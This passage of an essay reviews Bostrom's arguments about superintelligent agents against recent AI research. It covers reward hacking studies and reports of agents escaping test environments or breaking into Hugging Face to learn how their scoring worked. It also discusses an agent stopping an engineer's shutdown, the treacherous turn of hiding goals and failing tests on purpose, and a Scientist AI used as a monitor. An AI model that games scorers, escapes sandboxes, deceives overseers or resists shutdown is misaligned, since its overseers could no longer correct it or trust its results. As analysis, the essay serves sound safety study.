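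Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they measured in models hardly changed when they translated the questions, rephrased them or relabeled the options. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead changed the task around the question. They told each of five models that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and had it reason briefly before choosing between two outcomes. In a fifth condition, the models got only the question.

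The overall ranking of 50 outcomes changed little between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But on average, 60.8% of the outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other contexts.

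In a related test, Trhlik and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B compare countries on qualities such as beauty and democracy. Changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons, but paraphrasing the question did so in only 3 of 30.

One could reply that the model may be estimating what the user would like to read, just as people write differently for Reddit than for a teacher without changing their values. Trhlik and colleagues say they didn't separate this explanation from a change in the model's own preferences. But the reply also applies to a question asked without context, where the model may be estimating what a researcher expects. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) similarly questioned whether surveys of models' cultural values describe the model or the design of the survey, and concluded that the survey method has significant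 limitations.

Stated preferences may also fail to predict what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examines a gap between utilities and behavior. It first repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, so the method still works. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) gave models tasks that required choosing actions with uncertain results. Utilities inferred from those actions described the models' behavior substantially better than the preferences the models stated.

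The broad order of stated preferences is thus fairly stable, with nuclear war ranked worse than debt whatever the context. The claim that a model values ten of one country's citizens as much as one of another's is much less well supported, because such a ratio depends on the task and magnifies small errors.

### Systematic and incoherent failures

An agent that pursued a fixed wrong goal should fail in the same direction every time, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran to the end of one level after another. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far the failures of language models follow this pattern. They ran each model many times on the same task and divided its error into two parts:

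error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7 half of the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is exactly right, so all of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". (For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula for probabilities.)

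They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned or acted for longer. The share was also higher in longer attempts at the same question than in shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate, so the pattern doesn't seem to arise only because hard questions take more reasoning.

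Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the transformers got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

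Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support this only in part, because error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 while variance falls from 3 to 1.5, the share of variance rises from a third to 60%, even though both kinds of error have shrunk. Bias can also come from a false belief rather than a wrong goal, as when a model always names Sydney as Australia's capital.

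The choice of tasks matters even more. The tasks all had a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues think training had not rewarded the wrong thing on them to any meaningful extent. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to become the main source of error as models improve, because the other sources shrink. Their results are therefore evidence about models that try to do what they were trained to do and fail, but not about how a capable model behaves when the training objective itself was wrong.

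### Does training produce reward seekers?

Bostrom's case against reinforcement learning assumed that the trained agent's final goal is reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that this doesn't follow from how training works. The training procedure uses reward only to calculate changes to the weights, so the network doesn't have to represent reward or pursue it for training to work.

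Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza, for example, would skip the pizza if it could get the reward only that way. AIXI is a reward optimizer by definition. A network rewarded for eating pizza might instead learn to pursue pizza, just as the CoinRun agent learned to move right.

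In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly. The quiz model was trained with one of these methods. *Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between the states an agent aims for and the measure of success it learns from. People keep aiming and learning throughout life, but an agent that stops learning before it goes into use only keeps aiming.

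Turner's argument shows that reward seeking isn't guaranteed, but it could still be likely. There is some reason to expect it in language models, because their training text includes a lot about tests, graders and ways of cheating. Suppose a model can solve 80 out of 100 programming tasks and could fool the tests on 5 of the others. It earns 80 points if it only tries to solve the tasks, and 85 if it does whatever passes the tests. Training will favor the second policy if the model ever happens to find the tricks. In CoinRun, unusual levels changed what the agents learned even though they made up only 2% of the training set. Rare chances to cheat might have a similar effect, though results from a game-playing network are weak evidence about language models.

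Reward hacking is when a system gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. *Against Proxy*, a philosophy paper, ties it to simplified reward functions and to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wireheading is narrower, since it requires the agent to interfere with the reward itself. A model that writes code to fool a test is hacking its reward, but we can't conclude from this alone that it has reward as a goal, since it could instead have learned a habit of getting tests to pass.

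In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns from such cheating. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where they knew those tricks would work. One trick was to end the program early with the signal that normally means success. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. For example, it sabotaged code meant for AI safety research and cooperated with malicious users.

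The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction telling the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. The reward was the same in both cases, so it can't alone have determined what the model learned. This supports Turner's view, but it is only partly reassuring, because a network that doesn't pursue reward may still learn something worse than the task its developers had in mind.

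Similar behavior has since appeared outside deliberate experiments. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their restricted test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR, which evaluates AI systems, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, seemed to be mainly trying to find out how their test's scoring program worked.

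An agent that studies its scorer isn't necessarily a reward seeker in Turner's sense, because it may see getting a high score as its assigned task. To tell whether it wants the score itself or wants to do its task, a tester would have to make it choose between doing what the user wants for no score and getting the score without doing it. Even an agent that chose the score would differ from AIXI if its weights were frozen, because it would receive no reward and would be acting on a tendency it had acquired from earlier rewards.

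## If the ideal fits badly, do the book's warnings still hold?

Bostrom's main warnings rest on two theses about motivation, which he states in Chapter 7, *The Superintelligent Will*, without mentioning Bayes' theorem or expected utility. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal (p. 107). The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources (p. 109). Both theses could be true of machines that are very different from the agent in Box 1. Some of the conclusions Bostrom draws from them require stronger assumptions about the machine.

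### Intelligence without good goals

Bostrom argues that an AI could be extremely good at working out how to achieve its goal even if that goal were only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. A truly rational being might see that this goal is pointless, but an AI could lack that kind of rationality and still have a large effect on the world through its skill at achieving the goal (pp. 107–108). He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have a complicated goal, and a machine that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

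The thesis only concerns which combinations are possible. To turn this into a warning, Bostrom adds that a simple, meaningless goal is easier for people to code and for an AI to learn than a goal such as human flourishing, so a programmer who just wanted to get the AI working would choose a simple one (p. 107). He concludes that without a special effort, the first superintelligence may have such a goal (p. 116).

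This addition applies better to systems with handwritten goals than to trained systems, whose developers don't have to define human flourishing in code. But training can produce a goal that matches the intended one only until circumstances change, as happened with the CoinRun agents.

### The same means for different ends

If someone switched the sand counter off, or changed its goal to writing poetry, it would count no more sand, so it has a reason to stay on and keep its goal. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would help it count faster and check its total. It could pursue these five aims without fearing death or enjoying power. Bostrom expects many agents to share them (pp. 109–114).

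Bostrom qualifies nearly all of these warnings. An AI that can copy itself may not care whether any particular copy survives, and one that expected its programmers to build a successor with a similar goal might let them shut it down (p. 119). An agent with reliable advisers may need little intelligence of its own (p. 111). An agent may even benefit from changing its final goal. Suppose nobody will trade with a paperclip maximizer because it might break its word. It could get more paperclips by making itself value keeping its promises for its own sake and letting others verify the change (p. 110).

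Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) turn this exception into an objection to the orthogonality thesis. If other agents can partly observe an AI's utility function and react to it, the AI has a reason to adopt one that helps it bargain, make promises and resist blackmail. Its intelligence would affect which utility function it adopted, so intelligence and goals wouldn't vary independently. In a very competitive environment, AIs might all end up with nearly the same utility function. Bostrom's thesis survives as he worded it, because he claims only that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in principle, not that all pairings are equally likely. The objection is also little comfort, because a utility function that works well in dealings with other AIs need not give any weight to people who have nothing to bargain with.

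In Chapter 8, Bostrom combines the two theses with his earlier claim that the first superintelligence might get far enough ahead of all rivals to decide the future alone. Its goal could easily leave out human interests, and it would probably have reasons to gather resources without limit. People are made of atoms it could use and need many other resources to live, so humanity could quickly become extinct (pp. 115–116).

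### What each step requires

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to reduce the running costs of its computers by Friday. On Tuesday, the agent reads an email in which an engineer says she will shut it down on Wednesday. If the agent is trying to lower costs by Friday and can tell that a shutdown would prevent this, it has a reason to stop her. It would have this reason even if it didn't assign a utility to every possible world and its preferences about unrelated things were inconsistent.

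However, a stronger reason can outweigh an agent's reason to preserve itself. An agent that also cared about following the engineer's instructions might do nothing about the email. Instrumental convergence gives us grounds to expect a pull towards self-preservation, but the strength of that pull depends on what else the agent cares about, and we can't learn that from the thesis.

Whether an agent acquires resources without limit depends on what it values as well as how competent it is. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing, and each backup server it rents divides that chance by ten. The first server adds 9 percentage points to its chance of success, the second adds 0.9, and the third adds 0.09. An agent that cares only about success keeps renting servers forever. If it rents a server only when doing so adds at least half a percentage point, it stops after two.

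Bostrom argues that even an AI with goals about one small region of space would have reasons to harvest the rest of the universe, because technology would keep making resources cheaper (pp. 113–114). In the server example, making servers 500 times cheaper would persuade the agent to rent only two more. It would expand indefinitely only if the cost of each extra server fell as fast as its benefit. A goal such as making as many paperclips as possible is different, because each new planet adds about as many paperclips as the last.

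| Step | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
| A reason to avoid shutdown | a goal about the future, and the knowledge that shutdown would get in the way |
| Actually resisting shutdown | the same, with no stronger reason to comply |
| Acquiring some extra resources | a task that they would help with |
| Acquiring resources without limit | a goal that can always use more, or no concern for the costs |
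| Hiding a bad goal for months | a stable goal, good predictions about people, and few slips |

Bostrom calls the last of these a "treacherous turn". While an AI is weak, it behaves well because that is the best way to get its developers to trust it and release it. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it pursues its real goal. It might also fail some tests on purpose to hide how capable it is. Developers who saw their systems seem safer as they became smarter would wrongly conclude that making them smarter still would also make them safer (pp. 116–119).

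This doesn't require a perfect maximizer either, but the agent has to be much more consistent than the one that read the engineer's email. If its aims changed from one run to the next, as the errors in *The Hot Mess of AI* often did, it would struggle to keep up a long deception. The book's worst scenarios therefore depend heavily on how consistent future systems will be.

### Would more capable agents come closer to the ideal?

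According to the well-known coherence argument, agents should become more like expected utility maximizers as they become more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky presents it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on Arbital, a website of mathematical explanations.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for any swap it prefers. It starts with A, then pays a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again but is three dollars poorer, and it is willing to repeat the same trades. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits the agent's preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A. Yudkowsky says that such an agent follows a "dominated strategy", which means that some other strategy, in this case refusing to trade, would do strictly better.

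Inconsistent trade-offs are wasteful in a similar way. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a hospital administrator can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that will save one life, or $10,000 on hygiene training for nurses that will save an expected 100 lives. If he wants only to save lives and pays for the transplant but not the training, he could have saved more people for less money. Apart from complications with options too large for the budget, an administrator who avoids this waste must act as if he put a single price on a life, even if he has no such price in mind.

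John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern extended this kind of result to gambles. They proved that an agent's choices fit the maximization of expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
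- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it would give up B for a gamble between A and C if A were likely enough, but not if C were likely enough.

The coherence argument is that a highly capable AI won't keep throwing away things it wants, so it will meet these conditions and act like an expected utility maximizer. Yudkowsky admits that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he suggests that the mistakes a much smarter machine still makes might be too subtle for us to notice, so we could still treat it as coherent.

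Bostrom is more cautious, pointing out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs is certain to lose money only if a clever bookmaker offers it the right bets. An agent that never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, may lose little by being inconsistent and save a lot of effort (p. 111). The book's case for instrumental convergence therefore doesn't depend on the coherence argument.

### Behavior that fits any utility function

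The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that the conclusion has almost no content, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches on the floor maximizes a function that favors exactly those twitches, and nobody can exploit it through a series of trades that lose it money. So even if an AI maximizes some utility function, we can't infer that it will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, let alone seek power.

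Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the difficulty with a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. He ends up where he started with less money, as in a money pump, but he got the visit to Paris that he wanted. In the same way, the agent that traded A for C, C for B and B for A might have wanted to make those trades. We can say the agent wasted its money only if we know what it cares about.

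Grace accepts that coherence doesn't logically imply dangerous goals, but argues that it can make them more likely. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for a more limited membership than the original $5 one. Someone could invent a utility function that fits these choices. But if the assistant really wants its user to have both a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it decides. Its developers also have a reason to fix it, and a less wasteful competitor could replace it.

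Grace expects such changes to produce a more efficient version of the same assistant, and rarely one that wants to carry out some exact sequence of twitches. An agent that wastes less effort working against itself would also pursue its goals more forcefully. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward consistency is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

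johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, takes a different approach and considers agents that care only about the state of the world at some final time. This rules out Shah's trivial utility function. If the trading agent cares only about what it has at the end of the day, and would rather have more money than less, its three swaps are a mistake whatever else it values. But that assumption is exactly what Shah said the theorems don't supply.

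Training can remove some inconsistencies from an agent's preferences. If developers reward a trading agent for the money it has left at the end of each day, training will make circular trades less likely, but only those that come up in training and lose enough money to affect the reward. As in Bostrom's point about bookmakers, an agent has little reason to fix an inconsistency that nothing in its environment exploits. In the last section, larger models had fewer circular preferences but weren't consistently better at preferring improved outcomes, which is roughly what one would expect if training corrects only some inconsistencies.

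### Preferences with gaps

Thornley made a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He found that none of the theorems that AI safety writers usually cite proves that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorems show that some agents face guaranteed losses, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

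Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. But she might still have no preference even with the dollar added, in which case Thornley says there is a "preferential gap" between the options. No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would have to assign the album the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, although she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

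Someone could try to pump money from this person. She starts with the egg and the dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg with the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, since she never preferred the egg alone to the album. Thornley proves that the policy protects an agent from every money pump of this kind without making it act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan ahead.

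Yudkowsky's essay uses "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that agents who avoid a certain kind of self-defeating behavior have a certain kind of consistency. Thornley's title is therefore partly a dispute about words, but his point about completeness is substantive. A better reply is that the policy gradually closes the gaps in the person's preferences. After the first swap, she acts as if she preferred the album to the egg alone, and each further choice could settle another comparison. But if she had begun with the album, she might have settled the same comparison the other way, so we couldn't have predicted her choices from a utility function she had from the start.

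The philosopher Adam Bales (2023) examined the whole argument in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* Riley Harris, summarizing the paper, divides the argument into three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and we can predict what expected utility maximizers will do. Bales argues that all three are false.

Bales disputes the claim that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, pointing out that nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate continuity. An AI that regards some disaster as infinitely bad would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of it, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. The AI gets something it wants for its penny, so it suffers no guaranteed loss, though the trade may look foolish. Bales suggests that one could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption or use a weaker theory without it.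 He also concludes that asking which goals an AI is likely to develop may sometimes be more useful than refining a formal model of how it makes decisions.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler (2019) doubts that we should picture advanced AI as an agent with goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the institute that Bostrom directed, he writes that studies of superintelligence usually borrow an idealized model of human decision makers. He would look instead at how people produce AI systems and what the systems do. Developers build systems to perform tasks, such as translating a text or designing a part. Together, such services could eventually do everything that a superintelligence could do, including developing new services. No single machine would need plans of its own, and agents would be one kind of product among many.

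Translation shows why this is plausible. A translation system could become better than any human translator and use vast knowledge of the world, even though its task would end with the last sentence of the text. Drexler supports his case with the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, it can also be combined with limited goals that give a system little reason to preserve itself or gather resources.

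A collection of services also needn't behave like one large agent. Suppose three planning services vote on options A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. The group has the same circular preferences as the agent in the money pump, even though each service ranks the options consistently and so has a utility function.

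Drexler thought that general-purpose agents offered no compelling value and that competition gave people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. That part of his view has become harder to defend now that companies sell agents, built on general-purpose language models, that search the web, write programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Customers evidently see value in not having to direct each step. Even so, many of these agents fit his description fairly well, because a user sets a task, the agent works on it, and the run ends.

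OpenAI's agents were only taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, which shows that a limited task doesn't guarantee limited behavior. They seem to have been after information about the scoring. Such information would help with almost any scored task, so getting it is the kind of intermediate aim Bostrom had in mind. The agents didn't need a lasting ambition or a consistent utility function to pursue it. Drexler had acknowledged such dangers. He wrote that AI services bring ample risks and could help people build dangerous agents, and that the conditions for avoiding unplanned agent-like behavior needed further study.

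### Goals that nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also consider how developers make AI, but reach almost the opposite conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that companies grow their systems instead of designing them. Engineers understand the training procedure but not the billions of numbers it produces, so a system may have goals that nobody wrote into it. Training on difficult tasks favors systems that keep looking for a way to succeed when their first attempt fails, and a system that reliably does this behaves as if it wants something. On this view, the lack of an explicit utility function makes the problem worse, because developers can't read the system's goals or correct them by editing a line of code.

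Yudkowsky often compares training with evolution. Natural selection favored whatever led our ancestors to have more surviving children, but it made us want things like sex and sweet food rather than as many descendants as possible. Many people who understand evolution use contraception. An AI could likewise know exactly what its developers want and not care. Bostrom made the same distinction between understanding human intentions and sharing them, but he applied it mainly to an AI that followed the literal wording of its code.

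Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers vague theory, parables and analogies where its title leads readers to expect evidence. They aren't neutral, since their critics say their work will destroy the world, but their complaint has some force. The CoinRun experiments do support the claim that training can produce a system that competently pursues a goal nobody chose. But they also show a way to prevent this, since a few training levels with the coin in a different place did much to correct the mistake. Developers can test a system, find a mistake and train it again, whereas human evolution had no overseer who could foresee contraception and change our ancestors' upbringing.

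Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that this works only while developers can see the mistakes and survive them. An AI that knew about the tests could pass them and keep its goal, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. That possibility is a good reason not to rely on behavior alone, but we still don't know from it how often training produces a goal that is both dangerous and stable enough for the AI to hide. We would need to know that to justify the certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but not to argue for caution.

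### Keeping the learner and leaving out the agent

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" that would learn as a Bayesian does but have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. In terms of Box 1, the design keeps the learning rule and drops the utility function and the decision rule. After two green lights, such a system would report a probability of 4/5 that the third will be green, but it would not decide whether to take the bet.

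The system should also judge whether a claim is true, which is different from predicting what people would write. A language model would repeat the forum's mistake about Australia's capital, but a Scientist AI should treat the posts as evidence about what people believe and still give Sydney almost no chance of being the capital.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI to help human scientists and to check the actions of other AIs. Suppose an agent submits a plan to run a new chemical process. A theory with probability 0.9 implies a 0.1% chance of serious harm, and a rival theory with probability 0.1 implies a 30% chance. The overall probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3%. If the limit is 1%, the Scientist AI blocks the process. A system that used only the more probable theory would have allowed it, because 0.1% is below the limit.

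This proposal keeps prediction, the part of the theory that has held up best, and avoids AIXI's trouble with exploration. But no current training method gives a network an accurate posterior over theories of the whole world. The small transformers that came close to the Bayesian answer were trained on tasks with known priors. If the real network left out the rival theory in the example, its estimate would fall to 0.1%, and nobody would see a warning.

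A Scientist AI also faces two of the book's other problems. First, someone has to specify what counts as harm, which is a smaller version of the value-loading problem, though the system could use what it has learned about what people mean by the word. Second, a system that accurately predicts the result of any action needs little more to become an agent. A programmer could give it a list of possible actions, score the predicted results and have it carry out the best one, which would restore the decision rule of Box 1. A Scientist AI would therefore be safe only as long as the people controlling it chose not to do this, and the demand for agents gives them a strong incentive to try.
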